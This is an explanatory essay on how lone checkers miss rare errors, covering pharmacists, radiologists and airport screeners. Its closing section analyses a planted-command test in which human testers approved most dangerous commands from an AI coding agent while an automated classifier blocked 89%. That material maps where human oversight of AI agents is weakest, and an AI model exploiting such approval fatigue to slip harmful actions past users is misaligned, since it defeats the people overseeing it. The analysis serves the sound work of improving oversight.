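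If that is right, a hurried checker skips one step rather than getting slightly worse at everything. A pharmacy could then lose most of its protection against one kind of error while its overall detection rate fell only a little.

The students with 120 orders also didn't rate the work as significantly more demanding than the other students did, and their mood was no worse. Pharmacists, too, may not notice when they are going too fast. If so, a rule that lets them slow down when they feel overloaded will often take effect too late.

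In Family's experiment, 104 community pharmacists and 93 pharmacy students checked dispensed items, either with or without distractions, or with or without a second task at the same time. Among the students only, higher mental workload (the effort participants reported) was associated with catching fewer errors. Distractions made the work feel harder but did not change how many errors participants caught.

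This is mildly reassuring about experienced pharmacists, but it doesn't show that they can take on more orders, because the experiment varied distractions and extra tasks rather than the number of orders. It also doesn't show that effort caused the students' misses, because a student who finds checking difficult will probably report more effort and miss more errors whatever the load. Family also asked 40 pharmacists to keep diaries of their mental workload during a normal working day, and found that it was exceptionally high at certain times. A pharmacist who copes well in an experiment may not cope at those times.

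Trainees in radiology also seem to miss more when their workload is heavy. At one hospital described in Radiology Business, trainee radiologists had nearly three times the odds of missing something on high-volume shifts, and the hospital changed its on-call schedule as a result.

### Two accounts of Grasha's research

Two summaries of Anthony Grasha's pharmacy research, the main source of the 95% detection rate, conflict on the effect of workload. According to ISMP's 2019 list of studies, neither workload nor time on shift affected detection. But Pharmacy Times' *Mental Errors in the Pharmacy* reports that pharmacists caught fewer mistakes the longer they spent continuously on one activity.

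The two accounts of time are probably compatible. A pharmacist who is six hours into a shift but has just returned from advising a patient has been checking for only a minute. The Pharmacy Times summary also describes pharmacists monitoring their own work, whereas the ISMP figure is for checking someone else's. After an hour of typing orders, people are likely to read what they meant to type. So the remedy may be a short break or a change of task before the check, which the Pharmacy Times summary recommends, rather than a shorter shift.

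The accounts of workload are harder to reconcile. Grasha was one of the researchers who found lower detection with 120 orders than with 72, so ISMP's statement can't be true of all his work. According to the Pharmacy Times summary, pharmacists were more prone to mistakes when the workload was low or dropped suddenly, because they got bored and lost their rhythm. An earlier experiment had a similar result. Grasha and Schell (2001), in *Psychosocial Factors, Workload, and Human Error in a Simulated Pharmacy Dispensing Task*, gave volunteers either 70 or 80 minutes to fill 42 orders, and the slower pace predicted data-entry errors.

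If very light and very heavy loads are both harmful, a study that compares busy and quiet periods could easily find no difference. But filling orders badly differs from missing someone else's mistake, and neither summary gives detection rates at different loads. The finding "unaffected by workload" is therefore a poor reason to give a checker more orders.

### Busy pharmacies

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually count the errors that got through. In *Pharmacist workload and pharmacy characteristics*, Malone, Abarca and colleagues (2007) surveyed 672 American community pharmacies and used insurance claims from early 2003 to measure how often each dispensed combinations of drugs that may interact dangerously. The odds of dispensing such a combination rose by about 3% for each extra prescription per pharmacist per hour (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 1.028 to 1.048).

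That adds up to 34% higher odds for ten extra prescriptions an hour. The confidence interval for the odds ratio centres on 1.038 rather than 1.03, so the unrounded estimate for ten prescriptions may be closer to 45%. Malone and colleagues compared rates rather than totals, so the result isn't just due to busier pharmacies having more prescriptions to get wrong.

Busy pharmacies may differ in other ways, though. Their customers may be older and take more drugs, which would give the pharmacist more interactions to catch. Pharmacies whose software gave detailed information about interactions also dispensed more combinations of interacting drugs, and the information is unlikely to have caused that. Perhaps pharmacies with many risky combinations bought better software. A similar difference between pharmacies could explain part of the link with workload.

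Most field studies share this weakness. A busy day can raise the original error rate as well as the checker's miss rate. If rushed doctors write more faulty orders, more errors will get past the pharmacist, even one who checks as carefully as usual.

Counting the problems pharmacists catch measures the check more directly. Shao, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Workload of pharmacists and the performance of pharmacy services*, used records from two large medical centres in Taiwan, where pharmacists handled an average of 52 prescriptions per working day. The pharmacists suggested changes to about 30 in every 10,000 prescriptions. In both halves of the study, which ran from 2012 to 2018, each extra prescription per pharmacist per day was associated with 2% to 3% fewer suggestions. Suggestions about problems the software had already flagged also fell as workload rose, so busy pharmacists may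 have been passing over the alerts.

This supports the idea that pharmacists review orders less thoroughly when they have less time, but other factors may have affected the results. The software improved over the same years that workload fell. The hospitals also paid pharmacists up to about $3.30 for each suggestion they recorded, and a busy pharmacist may have phoned the doctor with a suggestion without recording it.

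The figures for dispensing errors are much less believable. From 2012 to 2015, heavier workloads went with fewer reported errors, and from 2016 to 2018 they went with slightly more. One hospital reported 13 errors per 10,000 prescriptions and the other reported 1, although their workloads were almost identical. That difference probably reflects what staff reported more than how accurately they worked, and it is far larger than any plausible effect of workload in these data.

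### Recalculating the Houston figures

At a large Houston medical centre, 50 pharmacists verified 1,887,751 orders between July 2011 and June 2012, and the hospital's voluntary reporting system recorded 92 errors. According to Pharmacy Times' *What Makes Pharmacist Mistakes More Likely?* (2015), the error rate per 100 shifts was more than four times as high at the heaviest workload as at the lightest. But pharmacists at the heaviest workload were also verifying several times as many orders, so the difference is weaker evidence for a workload limit than it seems.

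The table converts the published rates into errors per 100,000 orders, assuming typical workloads of 150, 300 and 500 orders and using two possible meanings of "shift".

| Orders per pharmacist | Errors per 100 shifts (published) | Errors per 100,000 orders, if a shift is one pharmacist's | Errors per 100,000 orders, if six pharmacists share each shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100–200 | 2.58 | 17.2 | 2.9 |
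| 201–400 | 8.44 | 28.1 | 4.7 |
| Over 400 | 11.11 | 22.2 | 3.7 |

The one-pharmacist version can't be right, because the overall error rate was 4.87 per 100,000 orders, and an overall rate can't be lower than the rate in every group it covers.

The thesis behind the study, *Evaluating Risk Factors to Commit Medication Errors in Hospital Pharmacy Operations* (Gorbach, 2013), explains the mismatch. It defines workload as the *average* number of orders per pharmacist per shift, so a "shift" seems to be the whole pharmacy's, with several pharmacists at work. Three shifts a day for 366 days makes 1,098 shifts, and 92 errors in 1,098 shifts is 8.4 per 100, which fits the published rates. Each shift would have had about 1,700 orders, or roughly 300 each for six pharmacists.

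On that reading, the fourfold rise in errors per shift becomes a rise of about 30% per order between the lightest and heaviest workloads, with no increase above 400 orders. The 30% figure assumes that every shift had the same number of pharmacists. If the lightest workloads were mostly on nights with three pharmacists, their error rate would be 5.7 per 100,000 orders, the highest of the three workload levels, but if they were light because nine pharmacists were working, it would be 1.9.

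The error counts are also small. Given 1,098 shifts in total, the published rates imply that at most about nine of the 92 errors occurred in the lightest-workload group, so the difference in errors per order could easily be due to chance. The rates by severity imply that only two of the 92 errors harmed a patient.

These findings are less reliable because they rest on voluntary reports. In the community pharmacy audit behind some of ISMP's figures, pharmacists found errors in 4.2% of finished prescriptions, more than 800 times the Houston rate. The audit covered a different stage and a different kind of pharmacy, but a gap that large suggests that many Houston errors went unreported. If staff were too rushed on busy shifts to file reports, the Houston study would also underestimate the effect of workload.

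The Houston study shows that more orders led to more reported errors per shift, which would happen even if workload had no effect on accuracy. It doesn't show that 400 orders is the line between safe and unsafe workloads. The researchers called for more work to find a safe maximum per hour, according to Drug Topics' *Pharmacist error rate rises as workload climbs*.

### Making radiologists read faster

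Radiology offers better evidence about time per item, though from a very small experiment. Five radiologists each read 12 abdominal CT scans at their normal speed and 12 others of similar difficulty at twice that speed. They made 6 major misses in 60 scans (10%) at normal speed and 16 in 60 (about 27%) at the faster speed, and four of the five did worse when reading faster.

Because the researchers set the reading speed, this experiment separates the effect of hurrying from the effect of having more work. In the time a radiologist normally takes to read 60 scans and make 6 major misses, one working at double speed would read 120 and make 32. At the normal miss rate, 120 scans would produce 12 major misses, so the other 20 come from reading faster.

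Doubling someone's speed is drastic, however, so the experiment is weak evidence about a department that asks for 10% more. Five people are also too few for a precise estimate, especially since some may cope with hurrying much better than others.

The link between speed and errors is much less clear in everyday work. A two-year study at a London teaching hospital found that speed mattered less than other human and technical factors, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (2020).

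Researchers at an American academic hospital compared brain and spine scans that a radiologist had misread with scans of the same type that the same radiologist had read correctly (Medical Xpress, 2023). The radiologists had spent longer on the scans they got wrong, according to AuntMinnie's *Neuroradiology exam reading errors slow workflow, boost shift volume*. Slow reading is unlikely to cause mistakes, so those scans were probably harder. A hospital therefore can't assume that its quickest checks are the most likely to be wrong.

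### Why errors turn up on busy shifts

*Effect of shift schedule and volume on interpretive accuracy*, the largest study of radiologists' workloads, covers 2.9 million examinations read remotely for hospitals, with 4,294 major errors. Shifts with at least one major error averaged 119 examinations, compared with 68 for all shifts. Almost the same difference would appear if workload had no effect on accuracy, so it is not strong evidence that overload causes mistakes.

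If one shift has 20 scans and another has 100, and every scan carries the same risk of error, the busy shift will on average produce five errors for every one from the quiet shift. Averaged over those six errors, the workload is about 87 scans, although the two shifts average only 60.

The number of examinations per radiology shift varied widely, with a standard deviation of 60. If the risk of error per examination were constant, shifts with errors would average about 121 examinations, and they averaged 119. Easier examinations on busy shifts could have hidden a fall in accuracy, but the two averages provide no evidence of such a fall.

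A smaller study by Ömer Kasalak and colleagues has a milder version of the same problem. It examined 49 CT errors and found that radiologists' workload was 21% above usual on the days they made them, according to AuntMinnie's *Could radiologist work overload cause diagnostic errors?*. A constant risk per scan would produce the same 21% if the standard deviation of a radiologist's daily output were about 46% of the average. Daily output would have to vary a lot for that to happen, so some of the effect may be real, but 49 errors are too few to tell.

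The same two studies' results on fatigue seem to conflict. In the remote-reading study, major errors peaked between the 10th and 12th hours of the shift, but Kasalak and colleagues found no rise late in the day. They looked only at office days, between 7.30 a.m. and 6 p.m., so most of their radiologists had probably gone home before the 10th hour. Fatigue may matter mainly on very long shifts. But the late peak isn't good evidence of fatigue if radiologists were also reading more examinations in those hours.

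### Errors per scan

In *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024) come closest to measuring accuracy at different workloads. They used the same hospital's records of more than 250,000 brain and spine examinations and divided errors by the number of examinations, so the longer worklist doesn't explain the result.

| Examinations in the shift | Errors found per 1,000 examinations |
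|---|---|
| 11–24 | 1.59 |
| 25–66 | 2.44 |
| 67–90 | 3.03 |
| 91 or more | 2.07 |

When the shifts were grouped differently, the rate was 1.34 for shifts of up to 19 examinations and 2.6 for shifts of 29 or more. All the radiologists were fully trained specialists, and earlier work on the same data found that years of experience made no difference to errors, so it is harder to conclude from Family's experiment that only beginners do worse under a heavy load.

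Ivanovic and colleagues recommend a limit of 19 to 26 examinations per shift. They say the error rate was 226% higher at 67 to 90 examinations than at 19 or fewer, but the rates were 3.03 and 1.34, so it was 2.26 times as high, or 126% higher. They also estimate that a limit of 19 could cut the department's error rate by 57%, but a fall from 2.36 to 1.34 is 43%. The corrected effects would still be large.

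The evidence for a limit of 19 to 26 scans is weaker. The researchers tried many cut-off points and chose the ones that separated the groups most strongly. This method tends to exaggerate the differences, and it doesn't show that anything special happens at the 27th scan. They also didn't account for the length of the shift, so the study can't separate the effects of hurry and fatigue. A radiologist with 26 scans in a six-hour evening shift has half as much time for each as one with 26 in a 12-hour weekend shift.

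The quietest shifts may also be unusual. The researchers excluded shifts with 10 or fewer examinations because many came from administrative days, but some shifts with 11 to 19 may have been similar days when radiologists caught up on a few scans at their own pace. But busy shifts may have contained more simple scans, which would hide some of the harm from a heavy workload.

### The shape of the curve

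In the neuroradiology figures, errors per scan roughly doubled between the quietest shifts and those with 29 or more scans, but rose by only about a quarter between shifts with 25–66 scans and those with 67–90. The rate fell above 90 scans, probably because there were few such shifts. This differs from the popular view that people cope with a growing workload up to a certain point and then fail badly. If the pattern is real, banning only the most extreme workloads would prevent fewer errors than people expect, and most of the reduction in errors would require very light shifts.

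Those shifts would be expensive. Cutting the rate from 3.03 to 1.34 per 1,000 scans avoids one detected error in about 590 scans. Reading 590 scans takes about 7 shifts of 80 scans or 31 shifts of 19, so the hospital would pay for about 24 extra shifts to avoid one detected error. The true cost per error avoided is probably much lower, because the reviewers found only a fraction of the mistakes. The paper cites major error rates of 2% to 6% in radiology, compared with the 0.24% detected here.

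In pharmacy, nobody has tested enough workloads to plot how error detection changes with workload. Reilley and colleagues tested two, and most field studies compare broad groups or assume that each extra prescription does the same proportional harm. A moderately faster pace probably makes checkers miss somewhat more errors, and a very fast pace makes them miss many more. Grasha's results suggest that too little work can also be harmful, but they mostly concern making errors rather than catching them.

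Any curve will also depend on what counts as an item. Shao and colleagues note that Japanese law allows a pharmacist at most 40 prescriptions a day, while many Houston pharmacists verified more than 200 orders in a shift. Verifying an order on a screen is a much smaller job than reviewing, preparing and handing over a prescription, so these figures don't mean the Houston pharmacists were working at five times a safe speed.

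Some people also make more mistakes than others. In the Pharmacy Times summary of Grasha's research, the 12% of pharmacists who had trouble with details and focus made 33% of the mistakes, about 3.6 times as many each as their colleagues. According to Radiology Business, Kasalak and colleagues favour a workload limit based on each radiologist's usual output. This would be fairer than one limit for everyone, but a radiologist who is overloaded every day has a high usual output, so the limit would allow the overload to continue.

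### A study that could set a limit

Ivanovic and colleagues call for prospective research in which only the workload changes. To study pharmacists this way, researchers would randomly assign the same people to several paces, say 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 orders an hour, with the same mix of easy and difficult orders at each. They would plant errors instead of relying on reported errors.

Researchers would need to vary the pace and the hours worked separately. If pharmacists miss more errors at 60 orders an hour even in their second hour of work, the cause is hurry, and if they miss more in their tenth hour even at 20 orders an hour, the cause is fatigue. The planted errors should include faulty labels, wrong doses and unsuitable drugs, because a hurried checker may stop checking for one kind of error altogether. Researchers would also have to count false alarms, because a checker could keep up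 their detection rate by stopping every doubtful order.

Such a study would be large but possible. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a 95% detection rate from 90% takes about 435 planted errors at each pace, or nearly 2,200 for five paces. With one planted error in every 100 orders, the study would need about 217,000 orders, roughly six weeks' work for the Houston pharmacy. The real number would be higher, because one person's misses tend to resemble each other and the researchers would want to compare different hours and kinds of error. In live work, someone would also have to intercept every planted error that got past the pharmacist, before it reached a patient.

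Even with those results, setting the limit would require a judgment about how much pharmacist time it is worth spending to catch an error. Suppose pharmacists caught 95% of errors at 30 orders an hour and 93% at 45, and 1 order in 100 was wrong. In a shift of 1,700 orders, the slower pace would take 19 more pharmacist-hours and catch about one extra error every three shifts. That is about 56 hours for each extra error caught, which would be a poor use of pharmacists if most of the errors were duplicate vaccine orders, but well worth it if they were tenfold overdoses of an opioid.

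## Can a checker stay attentive when errors are rare?

A checker with a light load can still miss errors if nearly everything they check is correct. Suppose 1 item in 1,000 is wrong and a pharmacist checks 200 items a day. On average, the pharmacist encounters one error every five working days, and more than a third of working weeks contain no errors.

In a year of 230 working days, about 46 errors will reach the pharmacist. Catching 90% of them means finding 41, and catching 70% means finding 32. The pharmacist is unlikely to notice the difference, because they usually learn of a missed error only if a nurse or patient later spots and reports it. Finding fewer errors feels the same whether the pharmacist has become less careful or the doctors more careful.

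### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British radar operators flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, looking for German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to pay attention, but they missed more signals the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

In experiments published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a clock-like dial in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement. In later experiments, it was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15 minutes.

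Mackworth's figures don't carry over directly to checking drug orders. A double step on the dial is gone in a moment, but a drug order stays on the screen until the pharmacist deals with it, so a pharmacist whose attention lapses for ten seconds can still look at it again. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction for mammograms.

### Boredom or exhaustion

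Psychologists have two main explanations for the decrement. According to underload theories, monotony lets the mind drift, so a checker needs more to do. According to depletion theories, watching is hard work that uses up a limited supply of mental effort faster than it can recover, so a checker needs less to do.

Much of the laboratory evidence favours depletion. Detection falls more steeply when events come faster, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. People rate vigilance tasks as more demanding than mental arithmetic, and in one experiment that the National Academies describe, reported fatigue rose by 120% in 40 minutes. Tasks that load working memory also produce a steeper decline, according to *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination*.

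But some results fit boredom better. In several experiments with complicated displays, detection hardly declined over several hours, although people missed many signals throughout. *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* reports that the prospect of money can reduce the decline, which is hard to explain if people have run out of attention. The feeling of strain doesn't show which explanation is right, since *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* notes that newer underload theories, based on mind wandering, can also explain it.

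*Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) tested the theories at an international airport. For four months, 22 X-ray screeners could inspect cabin bags for up to 60 minutes at a time, while 19 others kept to about 20 minutes. The researchers measured detection with fake threats that software adds to the images of real bags. In the longer sessions, detection fell over time only when screeners handled many bags a minute. If boredom were the cause, detection should have fallen most when there were few bags.

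Depletion doesn't fit perfectly either, because the screeners got faster as the session went on and sent fewer bags for a hand search. Buser and colleagues prefer Joshua Rubinstein's explanation, that people unknowingly save effort by deciding faster and reporting threats less often. Of the three explanations, this seems the most plausible for checking work. However, the screeners could stop when they got tired, which may have hidden some of the decline.

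These screeners also had targets to find more often than the pharmacist in the example, who waits a week for an error. About one bag in 45 contained a fake threat, so one came up roughly every seven minutes.

### Fewer targets, more misses

Rarity makes people miss a larger share of what they are looking for, even when they can look for as long as they like. This is called the prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to find tools among other objects on a noisy background. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

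Misses may become much more common when errors are even rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched bags for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The pharmacist's errors, at 0.1%, are also that rare. But players may have been less sure what the rarest items looked like, and checking a dose is different from finding an item in a picture, so the result doesn't imply that a pharmacist would miss 73% of errors.

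The game also shows that detection depends on how rare each kind of target is, not just on how rare targets are overall. A pharmacist who finds duplicate orders every day may still be bad at noticing a rarer error, such as a tenfold overdose.

### Demanding more evidence and stopping sooner

Signal detection theory separates two reasons for missing an error. The checker may lack the sensitivity to tell the error from a correct item. Or they may suspect an error, but not strongly enough to meet their criterion, which is how much evidence they require before stopping an item.

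Suppose the pharmacist's suspicion averages 0 for correct items and 3 for errors, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. The table shows what happens at three criteria if 1 item in 1,000 is wrong. The numbers are invented, but the first two miss rates are close to the ones Wolfe and colleagues found.

| Suspicion needed to stop an item | Errors missed | Needless stops in a day of 200 items |
|---|---|---|
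| 1.5 | 7% | 13 |
| 2.5 | 31% | 1 |
| 3.8 | 79% | 0.01 |

The pharmacist's sensitivity is the same in all three rows. If half of all items were wrong, a criterion of 1.5 would produce the fewest mistakes, counting misses and needless stops equally. When 1 in 1,000 is wrong, the criterion that produces the fewest mistakes is 3.8, and a pharmacist using it misses nearly four errors in five. A checker who only wants to be right as often as possible is therefore rational to expect no error.

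Raising the criterion stops being rational when a miss is much worse than a needless stop. A criterion of 1.5 makes sense if a miss is about 1,000 times as bad, and 2.5 if it is about 50 times as bad. For a tenfold opioid overdose, 1,000 seems reasonable. But at 1.5 the pharmacist has 13 needless stops every day, each of which may mean a call to an irritated doctor, while moving to 2.5 lets through only about one extra error a month. The criterion will therefore probably drift toward 2.5.

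The same shift probably explains part of the vigilance decrement. The National Academies chapter reports that people often become more reluctant to report a signal as a session goes on, without getting worse at telling signals from noise. That ability seems to decline only in very demanding tasks, such as detecting faint signals that come quickly.

*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) explains that people also stop searching sooner when targets are rare. A more suspicious checker would still miss an error they never looked at. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of students searching for a rare T or O among 24 letters. The students missed 32% of the targets, and in more than half of those misses their eyes had never landed on the target.

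Another possible cause is drifting attention, which Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) blame in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, after testing 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of displays. Some misses may also come from habit, because a person who has pressed "absent" a hundred times in a row may press it again before looking properly. These causes can all operate at once, which may be why the effect is so hard to eliminate.

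### Trained screeners and radiologists

Training does not remove the effect. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that American screeners missed more threats when threats were rare, though the result may not hold for veterans. Becker and colleagues count the study among those that linked rarity to a change in sensitivity, so a stricter criterion may not be the whole explanation.

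The best evidence about experienced people comes from Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe's *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013). Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 breast radiologists at an American hospital. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the radiologists reported recognising an inserted case. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half had cancer.

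The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers at work and 12% in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed at work, seven were found by all six laboratory readers, so those seven were not too faint to see. False alarms were slightly less common at work (20% versus 27%), but that difference could be due to chance.

The comparison is confounded because the radiologists knew the laboratory session was a study. Evans and colleagues argue that people can be expected to try harder for apparently real patients than for a test, which would make the true effect larger. That is plausible, but people who know they are in a test also expect to find something. A hospital can't easily separate the two explanations, because radiologists would notice if half their patients had cancer. With only 50 cancers, the real miss rate at work could also be anywhere from about 19% to 44%.

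However, a laboratory study by Gur and colleagues found that prevalence did not change radiologists' overall ability to separate diseased from healthy cases. The radiologists' criterion for calling a case diseased may still have changed, and when the team reanalysed the data, they found a shift in confidence consistent with this. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, perhaps because the task was easy. Together, the studies make it likely that experts miss more when targets are rare, at least in difficult images.

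Whatever the cause, the mammogram study adds to the doubts about detection rates from simulations, where errors are usually common. But all of this evidence comes from people examining images, and none of the studies measured how the rarity of errors affects a pharmacist reading orders.

### Breaks and rotation

Checkers can counter fading attention by working in short spells. Mackworth found that breaks restored his subjects' performance, and European rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection before they take a break or change tasks.

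The evidence for such a short limit is weak. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020), professional screeners inspected simulated bags for an hour. Detection did not fall, with or without a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes, although the breaks reduced their distress. In the later field study, screeners with longer sessions caught 85.5% of the fake threats, compared with 85.7% for those with shorter sessions.

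The limit may be more useful on a busy line. Buser and colleagues cite an earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez, in which screeners who handled more than 5.4 bags a minute had a detection rate of 94% at the start, 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30. Their miss rate more than doubled, from 6% to 13%. At slower speeds, detection stayed level.

Buser and colleagues suggest letting screeners work for 30 to 40 minutes before a break, about as long as most screeners said they could manage. They also found that differences between screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in detection as time, load, date and hour of day combined. An airport might therefore gain more from finding its weaker screeners than from enforcing the break to the minute.

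Rotation also does not change the prevalence effect. A pharmacist who comes back from a break is fresher but still has good reason to expect the next order to be correct. A lone checker on a night shift has nobody to rotate with.

### Making errors less rare

Researchers have tried many ways to make people search more carefully for rare targets, and most have failed. Forcing people to wait before answering didn't solve the problem, and neither did using an eye tracker to show them which parts of the display they hadn't looked at. The tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare did disappear when people were told to pick the object that looked most like a target, instead of saying whether one was present. But this method requires picking an object in every bag, and when another team added the question "is it really a target?", the tendency returned.

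According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's team tried seven remedies, and only one increased the detection of rare targets. It was a burst of practice in which targets were common and people were told after each answer whether they were right. The benefit carried over to the ordinary search, where targets were rare, but false alarms also rose.

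Becker and colleagues repeated this with a burst of 50 displays, half of them with a target, in the middle of a long search. Scattering 50 planted targets through the search instead worked about as well. In two further experiments with scattered targets, detection of the real targets rose from 68% to 76% and from 69% to 74%. False alarms did not rise, but they were so rare in this simple letter search that a small increase would have been hard to see.

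This is a real improvement, but participants still missed about a quarter of the targets, and those two experiments added 50 planted displays to only 150 ordinary ones. At that ratio, the pharmacist with 200 real items a day would have to check about 67 fake ones as well. That is too many to be practical, and a realistic number would probably help less.

The benefit was also narrow. When every planted target was a T, people got no better at finding an O, and vice versa. Their eyes went first to letters that resembled the target they had seen most often. A pharmacy that plants only wrong-strength errors should therefore not expect its pharmacists to find more orders for the wrong patient. Feedback helped somewhat with targets that were planted less often, which is a good reason to tell people about every planted error they miss.

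Airports already plant targets on a large scale, using software called threat image projection. It adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and reveals straight afterwards that the picture was a fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that at many airports, screeners who catch too few fakes must retrain and pass a test before they can screen bags again.

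Becker and colleagues cite research that found airports using the system detected more threats than those without it, and that screeners found the work more engaging. However, the system's performance data are classified, so outsiders can't tell how much it helps or how many fakes it needs. The evidence in medicine is less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen, though a hospital with only one reader might still find them useful.

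Planting errors in short bursts may be more practical than planting them constantly. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a study in which new airport screeners performed better during a set of bags with many threats, and stayed better when threats became rare again. In older vigilance experiments, people who started with frequent signals also did better afterwards than people who started with rare ones. None of this shows that the benefit would last through a working week.

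### What planted errors cost

Planted errors that look fake can train checkers to spot the fakery instead of real errors. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of an airport's planted images, and 34% were rated visibly flawed or unrealistic, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for fakes added to loose items in a tray and 8% for fakes added to bags. Screeners at that airport caught 88% of the fakes, but some of that success may have come from spotting bad editing.

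Scores are also unreliable when there are few planted errors. If a pharmacy plants two a day, a pharmacist will see about 40 in a month. Someone who really catches 80% of errors will, by chance, score 70% or less in about one month in eleven. It would be unfair to retrain someone because of one month's score.

If planting works by making people more willing to stop an item, it will also make them stop more correct ones. In the table above, lowering the criterion from 2.5 back to 1.5 adds about 250 needless stops for each extra error caught. If planting instead improves where people look, as Becker and colleagues believe, the increase in false alarms could be much smaller.

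The worst risk is that somebody acts on a planted error as if it were real. In April 2006, a screener at Atlanta's airport saw what looked like a bomb on the X-ray screen and pressed the button that should have identified it as a test. Nothing happened because of a software fault, according to AviationPros' *Glitch caused Atlanta airport shutdown*, so she correctly called her supervisor. Officials closed the security checkpoints for two hours, and at least 120 flights were affected. The Los Angeles Times' *A ‘Suspicious Image’ Disrupts Atlanta Airport* reported that a hand search found nothing that matched the image.

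In a hospital, the greater danger is a planted error that nobody notices. Evans and colleagues gave their planted mammograms fictitious names and numbers and blocked them from official reports. The airport in the 2023 field study rescreened every bag that had carried a fake threat. A pharmacy would need an equally dependable way to pull back any planted order that the pharmacist had approved.

Suppose the pharmacy plants two errors a day, or 460 a year, and detection rises from 68% to 76%. That rise is optimistic, because Becker and colleagues planted many more errors than this. The pharmacist will catch three or four more of the year's 46 real errors, but will also approve about 110 of the planted ones. If the planted errors are as dangerous as the real ones and more than about 3% of those 110 reach patients, planting errors will cause more harm than it prevents.

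A practice burst on a training screen avoids this danger, because no drug can leave the pharmacy from there. But at a minute each, 50 practice orders would take most of an hour. None of these experiments tested whether ten orders at the start of a shift would work nearly as well.

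## How well a single person catches errors in AI outputs

Supervising an AI coding agent is a lot like being the pharmacist who waits a week for an error. The agent writes software and runs commands on the user's computer, often asking for the user's approval before it runs a command. Nearly all the commands are harmless, so the user may click "approve" dozens of times in a row. Without another safeguard, the user is the lone checker for the rare harmful command, such as one that would delete a database.

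### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published by the AI company Anthropic in August 2026, reports a planted-error test of people approving commands from its coding agent, Claude Code. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

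The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). An automated check using an AI classifier stopped 937 of the same commands (89%).

The testers also did worse in longer sessions. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The automated check's rate stayed the same throughout.

That fall suggests overload, although a habit of approving would have the same effect. Either way, it explains very little of the overall failure. If every tester had done as well as the early ones, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143 and still missed 874. Breaks and shorter sessions would therefore leave the miss rate above 80%.

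Even the fall between the early and late figures may be partly an artefact. Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the figures come from different people. The testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the command's timing was random.

Another possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. The testers had that evidence, because the prompt showed the whole command. But a command that an experienced programmer would recognise as dangerous may mean nothing to someone else, and Anthropic doesn't report how many testers would have recognised the danger if asked. Without that figure, it's impossible to tell whether they trusted the agent, didn't read the prompt, or read it without understanding it.

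### What the person adds to the automated check

The published counts are enough to work out how far the two checks overlapped.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the automated check missed. Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone.

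If the testers and the automated check had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of those 116 commands (13.6%), and the combined rate would have been 90.5%. A shortfall that large would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. So the commands that got past the automated check were probably harder for people too, and the dependence was somewhat above "high" on the nuclear handbook's scale.

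In this case, though, removing the dependence entirely would have raised the combined detection rate by less than one percentage point, because a checker who catches about one error in seven can't add much.

The calculation also assumes that people would behave the same way with the automated check in place. If they saw only the few commands that the software flagged as doubtful, they would have fewer prompts to answer, and a higher proportion of those would be dangerous. The research on rare targets suggests that they would then catch a larger share of the dangerous commands they saw.

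### Paid testers and real users

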